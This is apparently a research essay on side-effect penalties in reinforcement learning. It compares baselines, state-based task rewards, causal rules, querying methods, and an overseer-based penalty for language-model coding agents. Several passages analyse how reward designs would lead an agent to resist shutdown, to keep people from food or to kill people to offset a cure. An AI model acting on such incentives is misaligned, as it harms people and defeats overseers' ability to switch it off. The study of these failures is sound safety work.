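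Her answer works for the initial inaction baseline, where the agent has done nothing, but not for the stepwise baseline in the red light example. There, the pedestrian dies by default only because the agent accelerated a moment earlier, so the default already includes an effect of the agent's own action.

Shimi then proposed comparing both options, braking and carrying on, with the present state. The pedestrian is alive now, so running the light would count as the larger change. Turner said he liked this idea and often returned to it, but he thought it would give the agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown. The agent is now on and able to stay on, so letting people switch it off would count as a very large change.

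Turner also suggested training a simpler policy that behaves normally and using it in place of the noop in the stepwise comparison. In a car, this policy might follow the road and stop at red lights. At the front door, it might close the door on its way out. If the rollouts used this policy too, the vase would stay intact in them after the agent opened the door, so opening it would incur no penalty. Leaving the door open would then depart from the default, and the agent would be penalised when the vase broke. The result depends entirely on how the simpler policy behaves, and somebody has to decide which behaviour to train. If the policy usually left doors open, the broken vase would be the default again.

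## Can the task reward protect the result of the task?

A designer can also keep the initial inaction baseline, which lets the agent gain from undoing anything it has done, and change the task reward. In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues suggest doing this with a state-based reward, which the agent earns at every step while the task remains completed, instead of once at completion. The reward is meant to make the agent lose more than it gains if it undoes the task.

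They admit that a task reward can't cover everything the agent should leave alone. But the designer has to specify what the agent should do anyway, and that includes which effects belong to the task. Vika adds that task rewards already work this way when a task requires some impact. The penalty applies to all impact, and the reward compensates for the part the task needs. She concludes that designers should require the task reward, not the baseline, to prevent unwanted offsetting.

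### A reward for as long as the result lasts

For the vase on the belt, both texts propose a reward of 1 in every state where the vase is intact (or off the belt) and 0 in all others. Neither reports an experiment with such a reward, but it is easy to redo the earlier arithmetic with it.

Let ρ be the reward at each step while the result stands, and d the deviation the result causes at each of those steps. As before, the result stands for n steps if the agent leaves it alone and m steps if the agent undoes it, and undoing costs c. Then

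total if the agent keeps the result = (ρ − λ × d) × n

total if the agent undoes the result = (ρ − λ × d) × m − c

Since n is larger than m, the agent keeps the result whenever

ρ > λ × d

The size of the one-off reward cancelled out of the comparison, but the size of this reward doesn't, because undoing the task also stops the agent from receiving it. Discounting doesn't change the condition, since the reward and the penalty at any given step have the same weight.

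In the belt example, n is 18, m is 6 and d is 1. With ρ at 3 and undoing free, the totals are:

| λ | Keep the vase safe | Put the vase back | Do nothing | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 12 | 0 | keep it safe |
| 2 | 18 | 6 | 0 | keep it safe |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all equal |
| 4 | −18 | −6 | 0 | do nothing |

Putting the vase back is never the single best plan. The agent keeps the vase safe for as many steps as possible if each such step is worth having, and otherwise does nothing. If a designer lowered λ from a high value, the agent would now switch from idling directly to the wanted behaviour. But the original proposal's reward of 1 isn't always enough to produce that behaviour, because when λ and d are both 1, the agent is indifferent between all three plans.

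In the front door example, by contrast, the agent should undo its action by closing the door. Suppose it receives a reward of 3 for every step it spends at the store, in an episode of 20 steps, with λ = 1. If it opens the door and walks straight to the store, it arrives at step 2, just as the wind breaks the vase at home. It then receives 3 and loses 1 at each of 19 steps, for a total of 38. If it stops to close the door, it arrives at step 3 and receives 3 at each of 18 steps with no penalty, for a total of 54, so it closes the door. The task reward depends only on being at the store, so it gives the agent no reason to leave the door open except the step it saves.

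That saved step puts an upper limit on ρ. By closing the door, the agent delays the whole stream of reward by one step and loses ρ in reward, but it avoids a penalty of λ at each of 19 steps. If ρ is above 19λ, the agent leaves the door open. So ρ must lie between λ and 19λ to both protect the rescued vase and get the door closed. This range is comfortable and widens with a longer episode, but if a designer set ρ very high to be safe, the agent would no longer close the door.

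The condition also has to hold for as long as the result lasts, and deviations can grow. Suppose the task is to build the bridge from the earlier example, with ρ at 1.5 and λ at 1. At first the bridge is the only difference from the baseline, so the agent gains 0.5 per step by leaving it up. Once families have moved across the river and use the bridge every day, the deviation is 3 with the bridge and 1 without it. Keeping the bridge now gives 1.5 − 3 = −1.5 per step and demolishing it gives −1, so the agent demolishes it. To prevent this, the designer would have needed to set ρ above 2. In general, the reward must exceed the penalty that the agent would avoid by undoing the result when people depend on it most.

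### Which result does the reward describe?

In the gridworld, an intact vase is equivalent to a vase off the belt, because only the end of the belt can break the vase. In a real room, an agent rewarded for a vase off the belt could smash the vase on the floor, which would bring the world back to the baseline without reducing the reward. The reward therefore has to depend on the consequence people care about, which here is that the vase stays intact.

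Even a task reward that describes the task well protects only the effects it includes. Suppose Arbital's cancer-curing AI earns a reward at every step in which cancer stays cured. If it kills people to restore the old death rate, it avoids the impact penalty and loses no reward, because cancer is still cured. The designer could add the death rate to the reward, then hospital admissions, then pensions, but the list would never end. This seems to me the main weakness of the proposal, because Krakovna and colleagues justify it by claiming that designers can say which effects belong to the task.

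### Harm that comes with the result

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to the state-based reward: it may outweigh harm, many tasks have no completed state to reward, and it gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. Krakovna and her co-authors do not appear to have published a reply to any of them, though other work offers partial answers.

A reward high enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be high enough to make it accept harmful side effects of the completed state. This depends on whether the agent can get the result without those side effects.

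Suppose the agent can push the vase off either side of the belt, but pushing it off the left side knocks over a lamp, which adds a deviation of 1 for each of the remaining 18 steps. With ρ at 3 and λ at 1, the careful rescue, which avoids the lamp, totals 36 and the careless one totals 18. With ρ at 100, the totals are 1,782 and 1,764. The gap is 18 in both cases because both rescues earn the same reward. Raising the reward therefore does no harm here unless the careful rescue is slower and the agent starts to hurry, as it could with the door.

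Suppose the only free spot for the vase is in front of a fire exit. Rescuing the vase then means blocking the exit, and the deviation is 2. At ρ = 3 the agent still gains 1 per step, so it rescues the vase and blocks the exit for the rest of the episode, although the owner would rather lose the vase. With the one-off reward, it would have put the vase back and cleared the exit.

A reward between 1 and 2 would handle both situations, since the agent would keep a harmless result and refuse one that blocks the exit. In general the reward has to satisfy

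λ × d(result) < ρ < λ × (d(result) + d(harm))

The range of suitable values for ρ is as wide as the penalty for the harm. If the deviation measure gives a blocked exit a penalty of only 0.1, for example, ρ has to fall between 1 and 1.1. The designer also has to foresee the harm to choose ρ well, and Naiff and Goel point out that an agent may know of long-term effects that its designers don't.

Under relative reachability, setting ρ above λ seems to guarantee that the task reward protects the result, because that measure never exceeds 1. But the reward would then exceed the penalty for the result and every side effect combined. Lindner and colleagues fear that an agent with no cleaner way to do the task would therefore do it whatever the damage.

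Naiff and Goel compare the tradeoff between value and impact to the one between return and risk in investing. They suggest ruling out any action for which some alternative offers as much value with less impact, which leaves only actions on the efficient frontier. This would exclude knocking over the lamp at any ρ. It wouldn't settle the fire exit case, where rescuing the vase offers more value and doing nothing has less impact, so both are on the frontier.

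### Tasks without a completed state

Many agents collect rewards throughout an episode and never reach a point at which the task is done. Some of these agents, such as a robot that patrols a building, leave nothing behind that they could later undo, so their designers don't need a state-based reward.

Other tasks produce results one at a time. Under the initial inaction baseline, a robot that earns a reward for each parcel it delivers could gain by taking the parcels back. Its designer could instead reward it at every step for the number of parcels with their recipients, so that the reward depends on the current state instead of on each delivery.

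This works until somebody uses the result. If the robot delivers lunches and is rewarded for every lunch on a table, it loses reward when people eat. It would then have a reason to keep them from their food, much like the agents that took the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues' test for interference would miss this because it leaves out the task reward. The vase example has the same problem in a milder form, since an agent rewarded for an intact vase has a reason to stop the vase's owner from throwing it away.

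A designer could specify the state "delivered, and either uneaten or eaten by the right person", which would be enough for lunches. An equivalent is hard to specify for research, teaching or running a company. The objection therefore holds for tasks with lasting results that are hard to describe as a state.

### Shutdown

An agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes its task loses future reward if people switch it off. In the belt example with ρ = 3 and λ = 1, the agent gains 2 at every step that the vase is safe. If its owner switches it off after step 10, it loses 20.

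The one-off reward also affects whether the agent prefers to be shut down. After the rescue, the agent can only receive penalties, so if it can't put the vase back, it would do better to end the episode at once. Turner and colleagues want an agent that accepts shutdown but has no reason to shut itself down, and neither reward alone achieves this.

An absolute penalty can help, as it did in the off-switch experiments. Suppose people planned to switch the agent off after step 10 whatever it did, and staying on would add a deviation of 4. Disabling the switch would give the agent 3 − 1 − 4 = −2 per step, so it would accept shutdown.

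Those experiments are only partly reassuring, because the agents were working towards a single reward for reaching a goal and so had no ongoing reward to protect. Krakovna and colleagues also note that the result does not hold in another gridworld, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

The penalty also helps only when people would have shut the agent down even if it had done nothing. But people are most likely to switch off an agent because of something it has done. In that case the agent is still running in the baseline, so accepting shutdown counts as a deviation, and the penalty gives the agent a further reason to resist.

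*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors, which Lindner and colleagues cite, contains a possible answer. In its model, a human can press a robot's off switch, and the robot can disable the switch. The robot aims to satisfy the human's preferences but is uncertain what they are, so it has a positive incentive to leave the switch alone, provided the human isn't too irrational.

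Suppose a robot thinks there is an 80% chance that guarding the vase is worth 3 to the owner and a 20% chance that it is worth −10. If the robot disables its off switch, the expected value is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.4. If it leaves the switch alone and the owner presses it only in the bad case, the expected value is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. A robot that was certain of the 3 would gain nothing by leaving the switch alone, and would lose the 3 whenever the owner pressed it by mistake.

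*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports this last point with a model in which the robot estimates a human's preferences from what the human communicates. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If the human's rationality is bounded, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may disable the switch.

A fixed state-based reward has no such uncertainty. An intact vase is worth ρ at every step, whatever the owner does, so the agent learns nothing from someone reaching for the switch. To use this answer, the designer would have to treat ρ as an estimate that people's behaviour can revise. The 2025 paper also leaves repeated interactions for future work, and these include the case where an agent earns a reward at every step after finishing.

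### Restarting the baseline at each reward

Vika offers a fallback for designers who can't write a reward that protects the result. The agent keeps its one-off reward, and the initial inaction baseline restarts from the current state whenever the agent receives a reward. The penalty then compares the world with what would have happened had the agent done nothing since its last reward.

The new baseline keeps changing after the restart. A newsletter summary described it as the last rewarded state itself, but Vika replied that this would be a starting-state baseline. A fixed baseline would bring back the incentive to interfere.

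In the belt example, the agent receives the reward of 50 when it takes the vase off the belt at the end of step 2. The baseline then restarts with the vase safe, and the vase stays safe if the agent does nothing. Leaving the vase off the belt therefore gives a total of 50. Putting it back adds a penalty of 1 for each of the 12 steps in which the vase is broken, which reduces the total to 38. Because the baseline now includes the rescue, the agent has no reason to undo it.

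If the only reward in the front door example is at the store, the baseline doesn't restart before the agent gets there. The agent therefore closes the door, as it did with the ordinary initial inaction baseline.

This depends on the vase breaking before the agent reaches the store. Suppose the wind takes five steps to knock it over and the agent arrives after two. The baseline then restarts from a world where the door is open and the vase is about to fall, so the vase breaks in the baseline too and the agent never incurs a penalty for it.

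For this reason Vika keeps inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. When the reward arrives, the algorithm compares a rollout from the current state with one from the old baseline. The vase breaks three steps later in one rollout and never in the other. With γ at 0.9, the rollout values differ by 0.9³, or about 0.73, so leaving the door open adds a penalty of about 0.73λ and the agent again does better to close it. The comparison also penalises the agent for the rescued vase on the belt, but only once, and putting the vase back doesn't undo that penalty.

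Rollouts don't help when the agent can tidy up only after it finishes the task. For example, an agent changing a light bulb needs its ladder until the bulb is in. It receives the reward while the ladder is still up, and the baseline restarts with the ladder there. The rollout penalises the agent for the ladder, but putting it away afterwards doesn't cancel the penalty. After each reward, the method therefore has the same fault as the stepwise baseline for anything the agent was still using to do the task. The state-based reward doesn't have this fault because its baseline never restarts.

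Frequent rewards cause more trouble. In the coin puzzles of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each coin and can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them. If it gets a box stuck one step before it picks up a coin, the restart ends the recurring penalty after that one step. A rollout would add a single penalty for the damage, which the designer would have to account for when setting λ.

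Vika therefore limits the method to sparse rewards without shaping terms, which are small extra rewards for progress that designers add to speed up learning. If the agent received a reward of 0.1 for opening the front door, the baseline would restart with the door open. If the agent received a reward at every step, the baseline would restart at every step and become the stepwise baseline.

### The Markov property

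Both proposals still have the earlier problem that the baseline depends on how many steps have passed. Standard reinforcement learning assumes the Markov property, which means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A table-based learner therefore needs only one entry for each pair of state and action.

A state-based reward has this property, but the penalty from the initial inaction baseline doesn't. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would still be intact on the belt early in the episode but broken later. So the same state, with the vase safe on the floor, can incur different penalties at step 3 and step 15. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, the agent can't observe the time step, so it couldn't tell these cases apart. A restarting baseline requires even more memory, because it depends on the state at the last reward and the number of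 steps since.

The designer could add the step number to the state, but a 20-step episode could then require up to 20 times as many table entries. Vika would instead draw a single baseline state at random, which avoids enlarging the table. She expects a Markov version of the initial inaction baseline to avoid interference too, but a single fixed state can bring interference back.

Suppose that in an idle episode of 20 steps a person eats a dish of sushi at step 16, so the dish is uneaten in 15 of the 20 states and eaten in 5. At each of the last five steps, the world differs from the randomly drawn state with probability 0.75 if the agent lets the person eat and 0.25 if it takes the dish away. Taking the dish away lowers the expected penalty by 0.5λ per step, or 2.5λ in all, so the agent has a reason to interfere with anything that happens late in the episode.

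Her other proposal is a single penalty at the start. It avoids the interference because the planned course and the idle one run for the same random number of steps, but the agent still has an incentive to offset. If that number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20, the plan that keeps the vase safe differs from the idle course in 18 cases out of 20, and the plan that puts it back differs in 6. With a one-off reward of 50 and λ at 1, keeping the vase safe totals 49.1 and putting it back totals 49.7, so the agent still puts it back. With a state-based reward of 3 per step, the totals are 53.1 and 17.7, so the agent keeps the vase safe.

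## Can the agent work out which effects belong to the task?

A state-based reward protects only the consequences that the designer thought to include. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent with a causal model could find the others itself.

### The causal rule

A causal graph is a diagram in which each node is a variable, such as whether a door is open. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, and the second is called a child of the first. A node's descendants are its children, their children and so on.

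Lindner and colleagues propose finding the goal state in such a graph and treating its children as the consequences of the task. The baseline should then stop the agent from interfering with those children and let it offset anything else. For the vase on the belt, the graph is:

agent lifts the vase → vase off the belt (goal) → vase intact

The intact vase is a child of the goal, so the agent may not put the vase back and let it break. The front door needs two lines:

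agent opens the door → door open → agent at the store (goal) → agent can buy food

door open → wind in the hall → hall vase broken

The open door comes before the goal, and the vase breaks because of the door, not the goal. The rule therefore allows the agent to close the door. It handles both cases correctly, which neither inaction baseline does.

Lindner and colleagues don't turn the rule into a penalty. One way to do so would be to use a baseline that takes the protected variables from the world as the completed task leaves it, and all the others from the initial inaction baseline. In the belt example, with a reward of 50 and λ at 1, keeping the vase safe would score 50. Putting it back would score 38, because the vase would then differ from the combined baseline for 12 steps. If the penalty ignored the protected variables, both plans would score 50 and the agent would be indifferent between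 them.

A baseline that restarts at each reward gives the same totals of 50 and 38, but it also removes the agent's reason to put away a ladder after changing a light bulb. The causal rule keeps that reason because setting up the ladder is a means of lighting the bulb, not an effect of the bulb being lit.

### A parcel in front of a fire exit

An invented case is harder for the rule. A robot has to deliver a parcel to an office, and it puts the parcel down in front of a fire exit. A designer might draw this graph:

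robot puts the parcel down → parcel at the office (goal) → recipient can collect it

parcel at the office → fire exit blocked

The blocked exit is a direct effect of achieving the goal, so the rule does not allow the robot to undo it. The robot may not move the parcel even a metre to the left, although the people in the building would want it to.

The designer could answer that the exact spot blocks the exit, not the delivery, and draw the graph differently:

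robot chooses a spot → parcel at the office (goal)

robot chooses a spot → fire exit blocked

Now the robot may clear the exit. The second graph is better, but the corridor is the same in both, so whether the robot may clear the exit depends on how finely the designer divided up the goal. If the corridor is so narrow that every possible spot blocks the exit, redrawing the graph doesn't help, because the delivery really does cause the harm and the rule cannot distinguish harmful effects from harmless ones.

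### Children or all descendants?

The word "children" causes a similar problem. Suppose the designer adds a node to the belt graph:

vase off the belt (goal) → vase never reaches the end → vase intact

The intact vase is now a grandchild of the goal and loses its protection, though nothing in the world has changed. The same happens if the graph has a separate node for each time step, because the vase being intact at step 3 is a child of the goal while its being intact at step 4 is a grandchild.

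So the rule probably has to cover all descendants. This would also protect the lower death rate in Arbital's cancer example, which follows from the cure only through the patients who survive. But it would also protect the self-replicating machines in the pink paint, and many effects of what the agent does after it finishes the task. Suppose a robot changes a light bulb, takes a short cut because it can now see, and knocks over a chair. The fallen chair descends from the goal, so the rule would not allow the robot to pick it up.

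Arrows also show only that one variable can affect another. Lindner and colleagues say the difficulty is separating the consequences of the task from states that could have occurred anyway. To separate them, the agent would need to predict what would have happened if it had not completed the task, which takes equations as well as arrows.

A rule needs to cover more than just children, but covering all descendants protects too much. Choosing where to stop in between seems to require some idea of which consequences people want.

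### Where would the graph come from?

Lindner and colleagues assume that a causal graph is available. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a template causal diagram for all Markov decision processes, with variables for the state, the decision and the outcome. But the rule needs a much more detailed graph than this template, which puts the vase, the door and the fire exit in a single state node.

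A designer who drew that graph by hand would have to think of each consequence in advance, which impact penalties are supposed to make unnecessary. An agent could learn the graph instead, but mistakes in it could lead the agent to undo effects that belong to the task. Suppose the cancer-curing AI's graph has no arrow from the cure to the death rate. The AI would observe that the death rate is below the baseline, fail to trace this to its task, and treat it as something it may reverse.

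Lindner and colleagues also leave open what to do when a task has no goal state and the agent collects rewards throughout. They suggest that causal influence diagrams, which add decisions and rewards to a causal graph, could provide the mathematics.

Treating every rewarded state as a small goal, whose effects the agent must not prevent, works for a robot that delivers lunches. A lunch on the table leads to someone eating it, so the rule forbids the robot from stopping them. The rule fails if the designer adds a small reward for opening the front door to speed up learning. The open door then counts as a goal, so the rule also forbids the robot from preventing its effects, such as a draught or a broken hall vase.

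### Later causal methods

Searches of the literature up to October 2026 found no work that implements the rule. One recent paper on side effects, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, averages the losses an action causes across several value functions but does not identify which losses follow from the task.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes the nearest later method, which trains an agent to have no incentive to use some "delicate" part of the state as a means to its objective. The training counts only an action's effects that reach the objective along chosen causal paths. On the belt, a designer could mark the vase's condition as delicate and leave out the path from that condition to the impact penalty. The agent would then gain nothing by breaking the vase. But the designer would have to choose which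 paths to leave out, so the method could enforce the distinction between wanted and unwanted offsetting only after the designer had drawn it.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, come closer to a test that could discover it. They define what an agent intends by its actions, and begin with this approximation:

an agent that chose action a intended outcome o if some other action a′ would have served it equally well, had a′ been certain to bring about o too

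In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start it, so the car is a side effect.

Whether the test counts the vase's survival as a side effect or as the purpose of the rescue depends on whether it uses the agent's preferences or the designer's. The agent is rewarded for taking the vase off the belt, so it would still prefer to do so if the vase were certain to survive anyway. Under the agent's preferences, then, the vase's survival is a side effect. The designer would see no need for the rescue in that case, so under the designer's preferences the vase's survival is the purpose of the rescue.

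The test also works for the parcel case when it uses the designer's preferences. Nobody would want the parcel left in the van just because the fire exit was certain to be blocked anyway. The blocked exit is therefore a side effect, and the robot may clear it.

However, the test doesn't separate means from ends. Ward and colleagues deliberately count every necessary step as intended, so a robot that fetches coffee also intends to acquire the beans. The open front door would count as intended too, so a designer would need another rule telling the agent to close it. A larger problem is that the test requires the designer's preferences, and a designer who could fully specify those would not need an impact penalty.

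### Asking which features may change

Another approach is to ask. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe the world by a list of features, such as the state of each door and the cleanliness of each carpet. The agent sorts them into three sets:

- free features, which it knows it may change
- locked features, which it knows it may not change
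- unknown features, which it treats as locked until the user says otherwise

It then looks for the best plan that keeps every locked or unknown feature at its starting value throughout. This is a hard constraint rather than a penalty, so it needs no λ to weigh side effects against reward.

In their main example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and others involve moving boxes or opening a door. Asking about everything would exhaust the user's patience, so the robot first works out which features could matter. It finds its best plan on the assumption that it may change any feature it is unsure about. It then treats the features which that plan would change as off limits, finds the next best plan, and so on. It never needs to ask about a box that none of these plans would move.

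If the robot may ask only one question, about at most k features, it calculates how much worse off each question could leave it, at most, than the best alternative question would. It then picks the question for which this maximum is smallest. In 1,500 simulated layouts with ten carpets each, the algorithm found a question as good as any that exhaustive search found. This shows that the calculation works, but it doesn't measure how well people answer such questions.

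The method would give the right result in the conveyor belt example. The task implies that the robot may move the vase, but whether the vase is intact is a separate feature. Unless the user says that this feature may change, the agent must not let the vase break. The agent also gains nothing by putting the vase back, because it faces no recurring penalty.

For doors, Zhang and colleagues suggest a further kind of feature, which they call revertible. The agent may change it freely as long as it has its starting value again by the end of the episode. This is wanted offsetting written as an instruction. What the agent does about the front door then depends on the user's answer:

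| The user's answer about the door | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| It is locked | looks for another way out, or stays at home |
| It is free | may leave it open, since closing it takes an extra step |
| It is revertible | closes it before the episode ends |

Closing the door by the end of the episode may be too late to save the hall vase. The vase is also a feature, so if it is locked or unknown, the agent has to close the door before the wind reaches the vase, even if the door itself is free. The parcel robot would likewise have to ask before blocking the fire exit. If the user refused and there was nowhere else to put the parcel, the robot would have no safe plan. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) deals with that situation, using as few questions as possible to find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

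The method's weaknesses come from its strictness and its need for a list. Because it compares features with their starting values, it has the same fault as the starting-state baseline. If nobody has told the agent that the sushi may disappear, the agent has to stop the person from eating it. This problem doesn't show up in the robot's world of doors, boxes and carpets, because nothing there moves by itself.

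The agent also needs a complete model of the environment, and somebody has to choose the features. In the worst case, the number of plans to compute doubles with each relevant feature, so 20 features could require about a million plans. A cure for cancer would change far more than 20 things, and the user would have to give an opinion on hospital income, pensions and everything else the cure affects.

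### Inferring preferences from how the world is arranged

An agent can infer some of the effects people want to avoid from the way they keep their homes. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people must have been avoiding it, and the robot can infer that it should too.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, built an algorithm on this idea. They assume that a person, Alice, has been acting in the environment for some time before the robot starts in state s₀. They describe her possible preferences by a set of weights θ on features such as the number of broken vases. The algorithm then looks for

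the θ that maximises p(s₀ | θ) = the total probability, given θ, of all pasts that end in s₀

To compute those probabilities, it assumes that Alice usually chooses actions that suit her preferences, but chooses almost at random between options that are about equally good. The robot then maximises a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the reward the designer specified.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone who didn't care about a vase in the middle of a room would break it on 60% of crossings, and someone who did care would break it on 5%. The robot initially assigns the two possibilities equal probability. If Alice has crossed once and the vase is whole, the probability that she cares rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%. If she has crossed twice and the vase is still whole, it rises to about 85%.

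In the experiments, Shah and colleagues' robot avoided a vase that nobody had told it to avoid. It also accepted side effects that people would want. In one gridworld, a toy train stops unless someone replaces its battery, and batteries run out permanently. An agent with a penalty on relative reachability would not use up a battery unless the task reward included keeping the train running. Shah and colleagues' robot saw that one battery was already missing and the train was running, inferred that Alice thought a running train was worth a battery, and kept the train supplied.

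The method failed when the vase was somewhere Alice would never have walked. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the intact vase was no evidence of her preferences, and the robot broke it. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it considered pasts in which she might have broken the vase, so it avoided the vase.

The test worlds include neither the belt nor the front door, but we can roughly predict what the method would conclude. If people go in and out of a house every day and the robot finds the front door shut, they must usually shut it. The robot would infer that they prefer it shut, and close it on the way to the store. If the robot believed that nobody had been out, it could not infer any preference from the shut door.

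The outcome is less certain in the conveyor belt example. If the room is full of intact vases that people have carefully walked around, the robot would learn that broken vases are bad and keep the rescued one safe. But the vase's position on the belt is also evidence, because somebody may have put it there to get rid of it.

Shah and colleagues also warn that the inferred reward will usually favour keeping the world as it was, which conflicts with any task that changes it. If the robot learned to value a vase on the belt, it could have a reason to put the vase back after collecting its reward, and offsetting would return even without an impact penalty. Shah and colleagues suggest separating Alice's preferences about the task she was doing from her preferences about the background conditions she was respecting, and keeping only the second set, but they leave open how to do this. Their split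 is close to the one Lindner and colleagues draw between task and environment.

The method also depends on knowing what people could have done. In Shah and colleagues' example, people need the oxygen in the atmosphere but did not put it there, so the robot would not infer that they want it. A robot that overestimated medicine might also conclude that people don't mind cancer, because they haven't cured it. New technologies will often have consequences that nobody could have caused or prevented before, and the present state of the world contains little evidence about whether people want them.

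### How much does an impact measure need to know?

The original hope was to limit side effects without first specifying human values. If agents need all this information from people, it is unclear how much of that hope remains. In the comments on Vika's 2020 post, four researchers disagreed about how much "semantic structure", or knowledge of what things mean to people, an impact measure needs. Stuart Armstrong began the exchange by arguing that a measure must distinguish a dead pedestrian from a startled pigeon.

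Alex Turner distinguished between stopping very capable AI systems from seeking power on a catastrophic scale and preventing unwanted side effects. If the first problem has a clean solution, he thought, it won't require semantic structure, because it may be enough for the AI not to gain much power for itself. He thought researchers could make a lot of progress on side effects without explicit semantic structure, but that a full solution would need it.

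Koen Holtman doubted that such simple models were enough even for the first purpose. He thought that power-seeking becomes catastrophic when at least two parties with different goals compete in the same environment, and that researchers therefore need models detailed enough to include those parties.

Vika wanted to use as little semantic structure as possible and hoped that agents could learn some of it by observing the world, without explicit human input, as in Shah and colleagues' method. The deviation measure could then use what the agent learned to give more weight to states in which cats or pigeons are alive.

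Holtman replied that such a measure still contains a lot of human knowledge. Even a penalty consisting of a single "do not like" button draws on everything in the owner's head when they press it. By the same reasoning, a penalty for departing from the present state of the real world contains an enormous amount of semantic structure, because people have arranged so much of that world. The dispute is therefore partly about words, since Vika was counting what a designer has to write down and Holtman was counting what the measure depends on.

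Naiff and Goel describe a case that favours Armstrong and Holtman. An AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that in a billion years this will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. Naiff and Goel conclude that measuring impact requires specifying what is relevant to people. Turner's measure isn't open to quite the same objection, because it counts lost options rather than displaced mass.

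Offsetting belongs mainly to Turner's second purpose, where he accepts that a full solution needs semantic structure. Deciding when to offset also requires knowing why people acted, which the pigeons and cats don't illustrate. An agent could know exactly how much people value an intact vase and a closed door, and still not know whether its owner opened the hall door by mistake or to let in some air.

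## Does the distinction matter for agents built on language models?

Agents built on large language models now write software, answer email and repair servers. People usually give them tasks in words, so they may have better evidence than a gridworld agent of why people want something. Offsetting matters for these agents if someone trains or steers them with an impact penalty, because the penalty can give them an incentive to reverse a finished task. It also matters if their work leaves behind changes that they ought to undo, which can happen without any penalty.

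### A penalty made of other models' scores

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is the clearest attempt to steer such agents with an impact penalty. It starts from attainable utility preservation, which measures impact by changes in how well the agent could achieve a set of auxiliary goals. Nobody can compute this exactly for a language model working on real software, so Overman and Bayati accept any function that gives an action a number, which they call an overseer. One example is a smaller language model that rates the action from 1 to 10.

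In each state s the agent has a few candidate actions, and the designer marks one of them, a₀, as the cautious baseline. The agent takes the action a with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where U is the agent's own estimate of how useful the action is and qᵢ is the score from overseer i.

The method also adjusts λ while the agent runs. The designer chooses a target rate α for bad outcomes and a step size η. After each action, the method observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

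new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α)

With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, one bad outcome raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions cancel one bad one. Overman and Bayati prove that after T actions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ_max − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ_max is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline. The proof assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss.

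Their main experiment uses SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. For each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three code patches with different amounts of effort. The least thorough patch served as the baseline. The most thorough had a 50% chance of containing a security flaw that the researchers had told the model to insert. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it with four random files from the project. U was higher for patches written with a larger effort budget.

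The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of issues an agent would solve if it ignored the overseers and chose at random between the most and least thorough patches, with the odds set so that it accepted the same share of flawed patches.

| Setting | Flawed patches accepted | Issues solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
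| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the rate of flawed patches near its target, mostly by choosing the baseline more often. It solved only one to four more issues out of 300 than random choice would have, so the overseers seem to have contributed little.

The results are better in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games in which players can lie, steal and hurt people to get ahead. In one game, played ten times for 100 steps, a target of 15% reduced the rate of violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. In another, a target of 10% reduced the rate from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward.

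Overman and Bayati also compared their adjustable weight with the original fixed λ, in a gridworld where the number of animals an agent might harm changes with the seasons. Both agents did harm on about 23% of steps, but the agent with the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the agent with the fixed weight. Adjusting the weight therefore addresses the difficulty of choosing λ in advance.

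### Undoing a step under this penalty

The paper doesn't discuss undoing, so this is an inference from its formula. Because the formula compares two actions from the same state, it has the same strength and weakness as the stepwise baseline. The agent has no reason to reverse a finished task, but if the baseline is to do nothing, the agent may also have no reason to tidy up.

Suppose an agent widened the permissions on a folder for an installer that has now finished. Five overseers rate safety from 0 to 10. Each gives 5 to doing nothing, which leaves the folder open, and 8 to restoring the old permissions. The formula uses absolute differences, so this improvement counts as a deviation of 5 × 3 = 15. With λ at 0.5, the penalty is 7.5. If U also runs from 0 to 10, the agent restores the permissions only if it rates doing so more than 7.5 points above doing nothing. Continuing the job with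 the folder open might also score 5, and would then incur no penalty.

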